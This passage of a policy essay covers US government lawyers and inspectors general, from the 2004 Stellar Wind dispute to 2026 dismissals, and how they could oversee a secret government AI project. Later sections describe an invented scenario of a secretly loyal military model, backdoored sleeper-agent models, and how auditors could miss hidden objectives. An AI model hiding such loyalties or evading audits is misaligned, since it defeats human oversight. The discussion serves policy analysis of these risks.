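Goldsmith and Philbin told the White House on March 6 that certain activities had to stop. Gonzales disagreed, and three days later he asked for a 30-day extension because Ashcroft might be well enough to sign by then. Goldsmith refused because parts of the programme had no legal support. The same day, Cheney warned Comey that failing to recertify the programme would risk "thousands" of lives. Comey replied that he could not support renewing some of the activities unless Bush modified them.

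On March 10 Cheney and other officials briefed eight congressional leaders without inviting anyone from the Justice Department. Gonzales later said the leaders had agreed that the programme should continue, but three of them publicly denied this. That evening, on Bush's instructions, Gonzales and Andrew Card, the White House chief of staff, took the new order to Ashcroft's bed in intensive care. Comey had heard they were coming and arrived first, with Goldsmith and Philbin close behind. Ashcroft told the visitors about his legal objections, then said he was not the attorney general and pointed to Comey. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes.

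Bush signed the order the next morning anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general. The new text stated that the president's powers as commander in chief displaced any contrary law, including FISA, and that Ashcroft had approved the same activities before. Ashcroft complained, and wrote in May that he had misunderstood some of the activities when he signed the earlier orders.

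Comey and Goldsmith drafted letters of resignation. At about 1:30 a.m. on March 12 Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, wrote by hand that he was withdrawing the bureau from the programme, and that he would resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without legal advice from the attorney general. Comey believed that at least five other senior officials and much of his own staff were also ready to resign. Ashcroft's chief of staff thought Ashcroft would probably join them, and urged Comey to wait until Ashcroft was well enough to do so.

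After a regular briefing that morning, Bush took Comey aside. By Comey's account, Bush seemed not to have known the full extent of the department's objections, although his staff had known for weeks. Bush asked for time until May 6, when the order would expire. He then met Mueller, who said that a presidential order alone could not make the FBI's work lawful. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey to settle the legal problems.

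Gonzales continued to resist in a letter of March 16, telling Comey that Bush had "addressed definitively for the Executive Branch" how to interpret the law. The next day Bush decided to modify some activities and end others that the department considered unlawful.

### Why Bush gave way

The White House wanted the attorney general's signature so much that it sought it while he was in intensive care. When the Justice Department withheld the signature, Bush's aides had to argue with the department, and the dispute reached Bush himself. But the NSA continued the programme because Gonzales signed instead. Goldsmith advised Comey on March 12 that the president's interpretation of the law bound the whole executive branch, so Comey did not order the FBI to stop cooperating.

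The threatened resignations were harder for the White House to get around. The FBI followed up the NSA's leads inside the United States, so the programme would have lost much of its use if the bureau withdrew. If the attorney general, his deputy and the FBI's director had all resigned at once in an election year, Congress and reporters would also have asked why. Bush had appointed all three, so he could not easily call them political enemies.

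The decision remained with Bush. The lawyers declined to endorse something they believed an act of Congress forbade, and he was free to accept their resignations and continue. This weakens an objection that defenders of presidential control can raise, that a few lawyers whom voters could not remove were overriding an elected president's judgment about how to prevent another attack. Even Brenner, though, thought Bush would have been "derelict" not to begin the programme.

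The outcome also depended on luck. Goldsmith had access to the program only because Philbin argued for it, and Bush was willing to listen once he understood the objections. A president who had known about the objections all along and didn't mind losing his attorney general could have found replacements.

### How much changed

Stellar Wind had run for nearly two and a half years before the 2004 dispute, and much of it continued afterwards. In a 108-page opinion completed on May 6, 2004, Goldsmith and Philbin approved the interception of al-Qaeda's international communications without court orders. The NSA went on intercepting them under presidential orders until early 2007.

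Even some of the activities that Bush stopped later resumed. In July 2004, four months after the confrontation, the surveillance court issued the first of four orders that gradually replaced the president's authorisations. That order allowed the NSA to collect internet metadata again, with tighter limits on which data links it could use and how many people could see the results. In 2006 the court began approving the bulk collection of phone records. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded in 2014 that this collection had no adequate legal basis either.

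Judicial approval was still an improvement, because a judge outside the executive branch could now set conditions and demand reports of violations. But the public knew nothing of the programme until *The New York Times* revealed part of it in December 2005. The hospital visit became public only in May 2007, when Comey testified to the Senate. In 2008 Congress gave the government broader power to intercept international communications than Bush had claimed for the part of the programme he acknowledged.

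The inspectors general later found that information from the programme had some value but "generally played a limited role" in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Nobody could be sure of that in March 2004, so the lawyers who refused to sign had to accept that Cheney might be right about the danger.

### The president's view of the law and the military's lawyers

On February 18, 2025, Trump signed an executive order called *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies*. It makes the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law "controlling on all employees in the conduct of their official duties". It also bars employees from presenting a conflicting interpretation as the position of the United States without permission.

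Much of this was already established practice. Agencies had long treated OLC's opinions as binding, and there is a good argument for the rule, because if each agency followed its own reading of a statute, the government would be chaotic and might argue against itself in court. The order also turns the claim Gonzales made on Bush's behalf in his letter of March 16, 2004, into a standing instruction for every employee.

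The order would not have prevented the revolt of 2004. Goldsmith had already accepted that Bush's view was binding, and the order does not forbid anyone to give candid advice in private or to resign. It has more effect on lower-ranking lawyers. Once the president has said that a surveillance programme is legal, an agency lawyer who believes otherwise can no longer act on that belief at work, and if the lawyer persists, a superior can treat it as disobedience.

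Three days after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was replacing the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He said he did not want lawyers who would be "roadblocks" to a commander in chief's orders. Some commanders complain that lawyers are too cautious, and a secretary may reasonably want legal advisers who help commanders find lawful ways to carry out a mission. But Hegseth did not accuse these officers of giving wrong advice on any particular order, and other military lawyers could conclude that they might be removed too if they objected to one.

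In early 2003, the services' senior uniformed lawyers objected in writing to interrogation methods that OLC had approved. Congress responded in 2004 by forbidding Defense Department officials to interfere with a Judge Advocate General's independent legal advice to the leaders of the service. The law does not protect these lawyers from removal, so the officers whom Hegseth replaced could not use it to keep their jobs.

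The threat of mass resignation was also tested that month, when the Justice Department ordered federal prosecutors in New York to drop a corruption case against the city's mayor, Eric Adams. The acting US attorney, Danielle Sassoon, resigned rather than comply, as did at least half a dozen other prosecutors in New York and Washington. The department's leaders accepted the resignations and found someone else to sign the request to dismiss the case. Unlike in 2004, the attorney general and the deputy attorney general's office sided with the president, and the administration was willing to tolerate the publicity.

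### Dismissals "pursuant to Article II"

The administration has also dismissed career lawyers, who, unlike the heads of OLC or most general counsels, have legal protection against arbitrary removal. The best known is Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, who was a federal prosecutor in Manhattan for nearly ten years. She prosecuted defendants including Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell (Bednar 2026, *Maurene Comey's Firing Exposes the Limits of Thunder Basin*).

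In May 2025 Laura Loomer, an activist and Trump ally, publicly demanded that the Justice Department dismiss Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, because of her father, James Comey, whom Trump had removed as FBI director in 2017. According to the complaint summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, her office asked her on July 15 to lead a major public corruption case. The next day a human resources official emailed her that the department was dismissing her "[p]ursuant to Article II" of the Constitution and federal law, and gave no other reason. She sued in September.

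The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 allows an agency to remove a career employee only for "such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", after giving the employee notice and a chance to respond. An employee who objects normally appeals to the Merit Systems Protection Board. The government argued that Comey had to take her case to the board and that the district court had no power to hear it.

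Judge Jesse Furman rejected that argument in April 2026. He reasoned that the department had relied on the Constitution rather than the Act, so the dismissal was not the kind that Congress had sent to the board. Two weeks earlier, a federal judge in Virginia had reached a similar conclusion about Mary Comans, the former chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency, according to the news site NOTUS. These rulings matter because Trump cannot dismiss a federal judge, but he dismissed one of the board's members in 2025 and the courts let that dismissal stand.

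The government then defended the dismissal itself on two grounds. The narrower was a statute under which each assistant US attorney "is subject to removal by the Attorney General". The broader was that federal prosecutors use powers that belong to the president alone, which the government called "conclusive and preclusive", so Congress may not restrict their removal at all. The Supreme Court had just held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, while Comey's case was pending, that the president must be able to remove at will the senior officials who exercise his power. That ruling helped the government, since few functions are more clearly executive than prosecuting crimes.

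On October 26, 2026, Furman (2026) ruled for Comey on both points in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*. He wrote that the attorney general may remove assistant US attorneys, but only for the reasons and in the manner that the Civil Service Reform Act allows. On the constitutional question, he relied on the clause of Article II that lets Congress give department heads the power to appoint inferior officers. For nearly two centuries, the Supreme Court has read this clause to mean that Congress may generally limit the removal of such officers too. In his view, a district judge could not discard those precedents just because more recent decisions suggested a different rule, and he thought the government's argument was wrong in any case.

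He added that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium" of the constitutional system. Both "equilibrium" and "conclusive and preclusive" echo Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown*, the case that Yoo had left out. Jackson used "conclusive and preclusive" as a warning, because a president who claims such a power is claiming that Congress has no say.

Furman's reasoning fits current law, because *Slaughter* did not overrule the older cases on inferior officers. A higher court could still narrow those cases. The government can argue that they concerned officers with much less power than someone who decides whether to seek an indictment.

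Comey's victory also shows how little a court can do for a dismissed lawyer. Furman declared the dismissal unlawful and awarded her back pay and retroactive reinstatement, but only until December 20, 2025, about when she appears to have started another job. She did not return to the corruption case. The ruling came 15 months after the email, whereas the decisive events in 2004 took less than two weeks. Her claim that the department also violated her freedom of speech and association was still pending in November.

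### The immigration judges

Immigration judges decide whether the government may deport people. Despite their title, they are Justice Department lawyers appointed by the attorney general. The administration has removed many of them under Article II. Two of those removed, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board.

On March 20, 2026, the board accepted the government's argument that the attorney general can dismiss immigration judges and other inferior officers without restriction. Furman would reach the opposite conclusion seven months later. In June the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews the board's decisions, agreed to hear the case with all its judges rather than the usual three, according to Bloomberg Law's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). CBS News' *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage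 for next test* reported in August that the court was due to consider the case in the autumn.

The case could affect many career lawyers and officials besides immigration judges, because in law an "officer" is anyone who holds a continuing post and exercises significant government authority. If the board is right, the government could remove their civil service protection by classifying them as officers. The judges' lawyers say the board's position undermines critical protections for career civil servants.

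The federal district court in Washington issued a third ruling on December 1, 2026. Tania Nemer, an immigration judge whom the department dismissed while she was on the bench, had sued for discrimination. The government replied that Article II allowed the dismissal. The court rejected that argument, as Raw Story reported in *Trump's DOJ dealt a stinging blow as judge rejects 'sweeping' power claim* (2026). *Trump cannot simply fire 'all recently hired female immigration judges nationwide'* (Naham, 2026) quotes the court's example of what the government's theory would permit.

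The court's example exposes a weakness in the government's position. If Article II overrides the Civil Service Reform Act because Congress cannot restrict removals, it would seem to override the laws against discrimination as well. Nemer has not won yet, but she can now demand documents and testimony about why the department dismissed her. These may reveal more about the reasons for a dismissal than the 30-day notice Congress receives about an inspector general.

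Even if Comey, Jackler, Jaroch and Nemer all win their cases, most of the lawyers who would matter in another dispute like the one over Stellar Wind would gain little. The president appoints the attorney general, the deputy attorney general and the head of OLC, and can dismiss them at will. The Civil Service Reform Act's rules on removal do not cover the CIA's employees, and at the NSA they cover only some veterans. A career lawyer at either agency who objected to a secret programme would have to rely on weaker internal procedures.

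## What these watchdogs could do inside a government AI project

A *government AI project* is a programme that the US government owns or directs, probably in secret, to build or run the most capable AI systems. The government had not announced one by early December 2026. But several departments run large AI programmes, and their watchdogs would probably have the first chance to notice a secret project.

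### Federal AI programmes in late 2026

The best-known programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025 to train scientific AI models on the Energy Department's data and supercomputers. It aims to build "the world's most powerful scientific platform", according to the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025). The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the mission's first year. Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies are contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to Wilkinson's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (2026).

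The Energy Department's inspector general covers all of this work and can subpoena documents from the companies. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) has authority over scientific research only if the research serves counterterrorism, and the Intelligence Oversight Board (IOB) covers only intelligence activities.

Congress has some influence over the Genesis Mission because the programme's director, Darío Gil, wants more money for it. He had spent months asking Congress for more, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). Outsiders may also be able to examine some of the programme's products. In August 2026 the department asked researchers and companies for advice on building open-weight models (Bennet, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026). Anyone can download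 and test such a model, so it is harder to hide something in one.

The Defense Department mostly buys its AI. In July 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four AI companies. Its inspector general can audit such contracts, though the Secretary can block sensitive investigations. The intelligence agencies publish much less about their AI systems. Each large agency has its own inspector general, and the Intelligence Community's inspector general can conduct reviews across them. PCLOB could examine an AI system that an agency used against terrorism, and the IOB should be told of any intelligence use that may be unlawful.

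No watchdog clearly covers the body that coordinates federal AI policy. Trump announced that body, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4, 2026. "Super intelligence" is his administration's name for AI of every kind. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the task force. Trump did not say what powers it would have or who would oversee it, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026). Christopher Fox, the Intelligence Community's inspector general, can investigate programmes that Clayton runs as intelligence director, but it is uncertain whether that includes Clayton's work on the task force. The White House has no inspector general.

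### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Private companies still build the most capable American models. On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The White House's later statements name SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, instead of xAI.)

Under the Accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, during training and use. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. A committee of independent board members should receive their reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the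 risks companies should watch for under the Accord, along with models that break into other systems. Several signatories had recently disclosed such break-ins.

The Accord originally had no deadlines. The companies have since agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same date. There is no deadline for an auditor to finish an assessment.

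All of this is voluntary, so a company that ignored its auditor would break a promise to the president but no new law. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", as Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, described it as only "a start".

The Accord also does not define who may audit or what makes an auditor independent. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or keep its greatest risks outside the assessment's scope. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the gap is real. The law entitles inspectors general to an agency's records and requires them to report to Congress. An auditor under the Accord sees only what the contract allows,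 reports to the company's board, and can lose the contract.

These arrangements offer little protection against a president. Clayton's task force, which negotiated the deadlines, answers to the president. If the government took a company's model and trained it further on classified computers, the company's auditor would have no right to see the result. The Accord could still help indirectly, because a company's safety team might notice an odd request from a government customer, but the team would not be required to tell anyone outside the company.

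### A secret project in the spring of 2027

Suppose a president wants an AI model that serves the president personally. This scenario is invented, but every official in it uses an existing power or repeats something officials have done before. The project is in the Defense Department, and the Secretary is willing to help.

- **March 1, 2027.** The president signs a classified order to build an AI system that will help senior commanders plan operations. Several hundred people are working on it within weeks. In a conversation that nobody records, the president also tells the project's head to make the model protect the president's personal and political interests, even where the law forbids it, and to hide this from other users. Four engineers know about the instruction.
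- **March 3.** The department's general counsel reads the written order, finds nothing wrong with it and approves it.
- **April 5.** A fifth engineer finds strange examples in the training data and complains to the department's inspector general. The engineer also writes to PCLOB.
- **April 8.** The inspector general asks for the project's training records. The next day the Secretary forbids the investigation on national security grounds.
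- **April 12.** The inspector general tells Congress about the block and gives the Secretary a "seven-day letter" describing the complaint. The Secretary must forward the letter by April 19 and explain the block by May 12.
- **April 13.** The president notifies Congress, with detailed reasons, of the inspector general's removal in 30 days. The president also finds that the inspector general's presence threatens "legitimate government interests" and orders immediate leave.
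- **April 14.** The general counsel learns of the complaint and withdraws approval. A single lawyer in the Office of Legal Counsel, whom the White House has chosen, writes that a military system may lawfully obey the commander in chief. The president dismisses the general counsel on April 16.
- **April 20.** The department tells PCLOB that the project has no counterterrorism purpose and refuses its request for records.
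- **May 3.** The engineers finish training, and the department begins to install the model.
- **May 13.** The inspector general's removal takes effect.

The IOB does not appear in this timeline because nobody has to tell it about the project. The department can say that a planning tool is not an intelligence activity. If an official reported the project anyway, the report would go to Clayton's office and perhaps to the IOB, which would inform the president.

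The table applies the same four questions to each watchdog.

| Watchdog | What can it see? | What can it stop? | Whom can it tell? | Who can dismiss it, and how fast? | Where the scenario defeats it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Department inspector general | All the project's records, unless the Secretary blocks access | Nothing | The Secretary and Congress | The president, after 30 days' notice in law; by email in January 2025 | The Secretary blocks the investigation on April 9; the president imposes leave on April 13 |
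| General counsel | What the Secretary and the White House choose to share | Nothing directly, but can withhold approval | The Secretary | The president, the same day | The counsel approves an incomplete order on March 3; the president dismisses the counsel on April 16 |
| PCLOB | Records about counterterrorism, except covert action | Nothing | The president, Congress and, within secrecy rules, the public | The president, by email, as the courts have so far allowed | The department refuses access on April 20 |
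| IOB | Reports that reach it, and information it requests about intelligence activities | Nothing | The president and the attorney general | The president, the same day | It hears nothing, or informs the president |

Of these watchdogs, the inspector general does best. If the Secretary obeys the law, congressional committees receive the allegation two weeks before the engineers finish the model. The inspector general's deputy would normally take over and could keep briefing the committees, although the Secretary's block would still apply. But many committee members might be hearing of the project for the first time, because a federal statute lets the Secretary brief only the chairs and senior minority members of the defence committees on the most sensitive military programmes.

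The timetable is also favorable to Congress because it depends on the president giving the required notice and the Secretary forwarding an accusation against both of them. The president could instead dismiss the inspector general by email on April 8, as in January 2025, before there was any letter to forward. The acting inspector general would then have until April 23 to tell Congress what the office had been working on.

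Moving the project to the Energy Department, whose Secretary has no express power to forbid an investigation, would help a little, but it would not change who can dismiss the inspector general. In either department, all four watchdogs would have had no reason to investigate if one engineer had not seen the data, recognised the problem and taken the risk of reporting it.

### Fewer people who can refuse

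A president could have ordered misconduct in a secret programme long before AI, but Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for the research organisation Forethought, that advanced AI makes the danger greater. In the past, anyone who seized or abused power needed soldiers, officials and technicians to do the work, and those people could refuse. If AI systems can do the same work, a leader needs far fewer people to cooperate.

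In the 2004 surveillance dispute, the FBI's threat to withdraw carried weight because the programme needed its agents. If AI systems had sorted the leads, searched the databases and drafted the agents' reports, the FBI director would have had less to withhold.

A smaller staff also weakens internal watchdogs, because inspectors general learn of hidden misconduct mainly from employees. Software that replaces an employee does not file complaints unless someone designs it to. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, but a project that trained its own AI assistants could skip that training.

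Training a leading model takes huge data centres, expensive chips and a large staff, so a president could not do it with a few loyal friends. But a small group that controls the last stages of training could change how a model behaves after everyone else has finished honest work on it. Of the hundreds of people who know about the model in the invented project, only five need to know about its loyalty at the start.

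In their report, Davidson and his co-authors distinguish between open and secret loyalties. An openly loyal AI system obeys one leader, and everyone who works with it knows this. A secretly loyal system appears to serve an institution but favours one person when it matters. Because models increasingly help to build their successors, a secretly loyal one might also pass its loyalty on to them. In 2004, officials could stop an unlawful collection of data by switching it off, but an inspector general who found a hidden loyalty late would have to trace every system that the model had modified or helped to train.

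A third danger is that one small group might have exclusive access to AI far ahead of everyone else's. Davidson and his co-authors think this could happen quickly once AI systems do most AI research, and that years of ordinary progress could then take months or less. At ten times the usual pace, a project would make 300 days of ordinary progress during the 30 days of notice before an inspector general's removal. The model concerned might already be obsolete when Congress received a lawful, detailed explanation of the removal.

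Courts would be even slower. The dismissed inspectors general waited eight months for a ruling, and Maurene Comey waited 15. Investigators could use AI to speed up their work, for instance to search millions of training records. This would help only if they had access to the records and to AI tools that the project did not supply.

### Finding a hidden loyalty

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) suggests that an inspector general's staff might struggle to find hidden behaviour in an AI model by testing it. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023, and code with deliberate security flaws when told it was 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training, especially in the largest models. When the researchers searched for inputs that provoked bad behaviour and trained the model against them, the model sometimes became better at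 recognising its real trigger and hiding the behaviour otherwise.

A model's loyalty to the president could work the same way. An inspector might question the model for weeks and see only careful, lawful advice, because none of the questions resembled the situation in which its trainers wanted that loyalty to appear.

The second experiment is more encouraging. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only question the model as an ordinary customer would, and did not find it.

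The law gives inspectors general the kind of access that the three successful teams had. Weights and training data are materials "available to the agency", and an inspector general can hire outside experts to study them. But those teams were specialists, and the researchers had left the incriminating data for them to find. In a real project, the four engineers could delete that data. They would also know which tests to expect and could check that the model passed them.

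Expertise would be another difficulty. Most of the Defense Department inspector general's staff audit spending or investigate people. Many of the specialists who could examine a model's weights work for AI companies, which might also be supplying the project. An inspector general who hired them would face the conflicts of interest that Desai describes in private auditing.

Even capable investigators would have to decide what to look for. A military AI system is supposed to follow the president's lawful orders, so obedience to the president is not evidence of wrongdoing. Investigators would learn most from cases where the president's wishes conflict with the law, but officials often disagree about what the law requires in such cases, as they did over the NSA's surveillance programme in March 2004. It is not obvious how a properly designed model should have responded to Bush's order.

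The NSA's inspector general judged that programme by whether it followed the president's orders. An office that judged an AI model the same way would approve one that obeyed every presidential order, lawful or not. Trump's February 2025 order on legal interpretation pushes investigators toward the same standard.

Inspectors general are better placed to investigate how people built a model than what is inside it. They can interview engineers under oath, compare the approved training data with what the computers processed, and ask who authorised an unexplained change. An unrecorded training run might be as suspicious as an unrecorded payment. These checks could catch careless conspirators, but a few engineers who controlled the logs might leave no evidence, and the extra training might use too little computing power to stand out. The inspectors' staff could probably detect some hidden loyalties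 in a model, but they could not honestly certify that it had none.

### The case for trusting the chain of command

Advocates of a national AI project think it would be more dangerous to leave such systems to private companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028, probably as a partnership with the leading companies, which he compared to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

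Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human, would have such military power that no company should control it. A chief executive with a superintelligent system could threaten the government. The government has a chain of command, long experience with nuclear weapons and secrets, and a constitution that divides power. Its soldiers, unlike a company's employees, swear to defend that constitution. He thinks it is wiser to rely on institutions that have lasted more than two centuries than on arrangements a start-up has improvised.

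A company's leader can remove a private watchdog at least as easily as a president can remove an inspector general, and voters have no say over either the leader or the watchdog. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the authority to dismiss the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him lost their seats. Three years later, the Accord's auditors still depend on promises by the companies they will assess.

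The chain of command can also discipline officials below the president, and the report on Secretary Hegseth's use of Signal suggests that internal watchdogs can still work at that level. If a general or an agency director secretly tried to make a military AI system loyal to them personally, the president would have good reason to want an inspector general to find out.

Aschenbrenner published his argument in June 2024, and events since January 2025 have weakened the part about the president. Trump has dismissed the inspectors general of the two departments most likely to host such a project, along with most of PCLOB, and no court has reinstated any of them for long. *Trump v. Slaughter* made it harder for Congress to protect their successors. A national project that relied on existing internal watchdogs would depend on people the president has shown he can dismiss.

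Defenders of the national project can fairly point out that none of the dismissed officials was trying to stop a president from seizing power, and that many more people might resist if a president tried to. Courts and Congress also remain outside the president's control. For example, the Supreme Court let Lisa Cook keep her post at the Federal Reserve, and Judge Furman ruled for Maurene Comey.

But Cook and Comey knew what had happened to them and could sue over it. In the scenario, only a few people know about the model's loyalty, and Congress learns of it from an inspector general who is on leave the next day. The constitutional checks that Aschenbrenner trusts can work on a secret project only if someone inside reports on it, so dismissing insiders also weakens courts and Congress.

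A single national project would also remove a check that private development provides by accident. When several companies build comparable models, they can examine each other's products, and none has a monopoly on the most capable AI. Merging them under one command would leave fewer outsiders able to recognise that a model was behaving oddly. Private control has risks too, since each company could have a hidden loyalty of its own. But with fewer outside checks, a government project would need better internal oversight than any one of several competing companies, and the government's oversight has weakened since 2025.

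### A guardian nobody could dismiss

One response would be to put the model under an official whom the president cannot remove, but supporters of presidential control have a serious objection. If the most capable AI gives its controller enormous power, an official who could switch it off, change it or decide which orders it obeys would hold much of that power, and voters could not dismiss that official. During an attack, the official might misread the law and disable a system the country needed. Chief Justice Roberts's argument in *Slaughter* is stronger for such an official than it was for trade commissioners.

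J. Edgar Hoover's career shows that the worry is realistic. He led the FBI and its predecessor from 1924 to 1972 and kept files on politicians' private lives. Presidents could legally dismiss him, but several hesitated, partly because of what he knew. In 1976 Congress limited FBI directors to a single ten-year term. A long-serving guardian of a powerful AI model could know much more than Hoover did and could use the model to act on that knowledge.

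This objection is much weaker against an official who may only inspect the project and report on it. Such an official could embarrass a president but could not command or stop the model. But inspection is harder to separate from control with AI than with paper files. The experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that a serious search for a hidden loyalty requires the model's weights, and anyone with a full copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model or retrain it to serve someone else.

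## Proposals for oversight that survives a dismissal

The simplest safeguard is for-cause protection. After the dismissals of January 2025, Democrats in the House of Representatives proposed it for inspectors general in a bill summarised in House Oversight Democrats' *Protect Our Watchdogs Act*. *Trump v. Slaughter* has put such a law in doubt, at least for inspectors general whom the president appoints. Most other proposals would leave the president able to dismiss a watchdog at any time, but are designed to reduce what the dismissal achieves.

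### Notice, files and successors

Congress could lengthen the notice period from 30 days to 90 or 120. Judge Reyes refused to reinstate the dismissed inspectors general partly because they had lost only a month of work, so a longer period might make courts more willing to order reinstatement. But it would be harder to defend in court, because someone the president had already decided to dismiss would stay in office for months. A president could also ignore the longer period, as Trump ignored the 30 days.

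Sending the inspector's open files to Congress as soon as the inspector leaves would probably help more. The 2022 Act requires only that the acting head give an account of the office's unfinished work within 15 days. Congress could instead require each office to deposit an encrypted copy of its working files with the congressional intelligence committees every week. An officer of Congress would hold the key and release it only after a removal, so nobody in the executive branch would have to take a risk to disclose the files once the inspector had gone.

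This rule should survive *Slaughter* more easily than a waiting period would, because the president could still dismiss anyone at any time. The likely legal objection is secrecy, since presidents of both parties have claimed a constitutional power to decide who sees national security information. A practical objection is that working files name whistleblowers and people whom the investigation may later clear, and a leak from Congress could ruin them. A president who wanted to defeat the rule would deny the inspector access earlier, so that the deposited files contained little.

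Congress could also fix the line of succession by listing several career posts in order and allowing no other choice. The 2022 Act makes the office's own deputy the default but lets the president choose someone from another inspector general's staff. Even then, the president could still dismiss the people in the listed posts. Ballotpedia's *Bill barring political appointees from serving as inspectors general introduced in Senate* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed at least five acting inspectors general in his second term, including those at Justice and Commerce. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the *Slaughter* opinion could give the president direct control over virtually all federal employees, although other precedents protect them.

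In October 1973, President Richard Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office after refusing to dismiss the Watergate special prosecutor, and the next official in line agreed to do it. The refusals delayed Nixon by only one evening, but the public saw them and the political damage was severe. In a secret project, a president could remove officials one after another until someone complied, without the public noticing.

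Trump has appointed several people from his own administration as permanent successors to dismissed inspectors general. In January 2026 Senator Tammy Duckworth and five other Democrats introduced the U.S. Senate's *Inspectors General Independence Act* (2026). Government Executive's *New Senate bill would bar administration officials from serving as an inspector* (2026) reports that the bill would bar a president from appointing the administration's own officials as inspectors general. Congress has long set qualifications for offices, so the bill has a fair chance of being constitutional. A president could get around it by choosing a loyal friend who had never worked in government, or by nominating nobody.

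### Quorums and supermajorities

After *Slaughter*, the Congressional Research Service suggested two procedural rules for agencies run by several members. A quorum rule prevents the agency from acting when too few members are in office, so the Senate can stop the agency by refusing to confirm new members. A supermajority rule requires more votes than the president's party normally has. If that party holds three of five seats and a decision needs four votes, at least one member from outside the party must agree.

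A quorum rule can do harm at a watchdog, as it has at the privacy board, but it is much more useful at a body that gives permission. Suppose the Defense Department could not deploy a new AI model until four of the five members of a review board had approved it. A president could dismiss two members who objected, but that would leave only three votes, and the model could not be approved until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

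The members would be using executive power, so the president would have to be able to dismiss them at will, which the voting rule allows. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, such rules can make an agency slow or unable to act. Two members from the opposition party might keep a defensive system switched off during an attack, and a president could argue that Congress had given the commander in chief's decisions to a committee. This argument is strong for the use of a weapon in combat but weaker for a training run that officials plan months ahead.

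A determined president would probably look for gaps in the definitions, for example by calling a deployment a "test". If the Senate agreed, the president might also fill the opposition party's seats with people who belonged to it in name only.

### Bodies that only investigate and report

Congress could instead limit an AI review board to reading records, interviewing staff and reporting. The Supreme Court left some room for such a body in *Slaughter*, and it would have a better chance of keeping for-cause protection than any inspector general with subpoena power and armed agents.

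The privacy board lawsuit shows what a statute protecting an oversight board should include. The statute should state the permitted grounds for removal, because the appeals court doubted that judges could infer them. The board should report to Congress but not advise the president or coordinate agency staff, because the government cited both tasks to argue that the privacy board was executive. Even with these provisions, it is uncertain after *Slaughter* whether courts would uphold the limits on removal.

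The features that protect such a board in court also make it easy to obstruct. An agency could refuse its requests, and the board, without subpoena power, could only complain. Congress's best response is to use its control of the budget. Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* reports that Congress once used the funding of the Commerce Department's general counsel to make the department give its inspector general access to records.

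For an AI project, Congress could release money in stages, each one 30 days after the board's latest report reached the committees. A president who wanted the project would then have a reason to give the board access. Congress could not make the money depend on a committee's approval, because the Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in 1983, but it could use the 30 days to pass a law. To enact these terms, Congress would need the president to sign the spending bill or enough votes to override a veto.

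### The Government Accountability Office

Congress already has a watchdog that the president cannot dismiss, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which belongs to the legislative branch and has about 3,000 employees. Congress created it in 1921 to audit federal spending. President Woodrow Wilson had vetoed an earlier version of the law because he thought a president must be able to dismiss the comptroller general, who leads the office. His successor, Warren Harding, signed the 1921 law. In 1932 President Herbert Hoover tried to dismantle the office by executive order, and a congressional committee objected that this would defeat the purpose of having an independent auditor.

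The comptroller general serves one 15-year term. Congress can end the term early only by impeachment or, after notice and a hearing, by a joint resolution for cause. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto, so neither branch can easily remove the comptroller general on its own.

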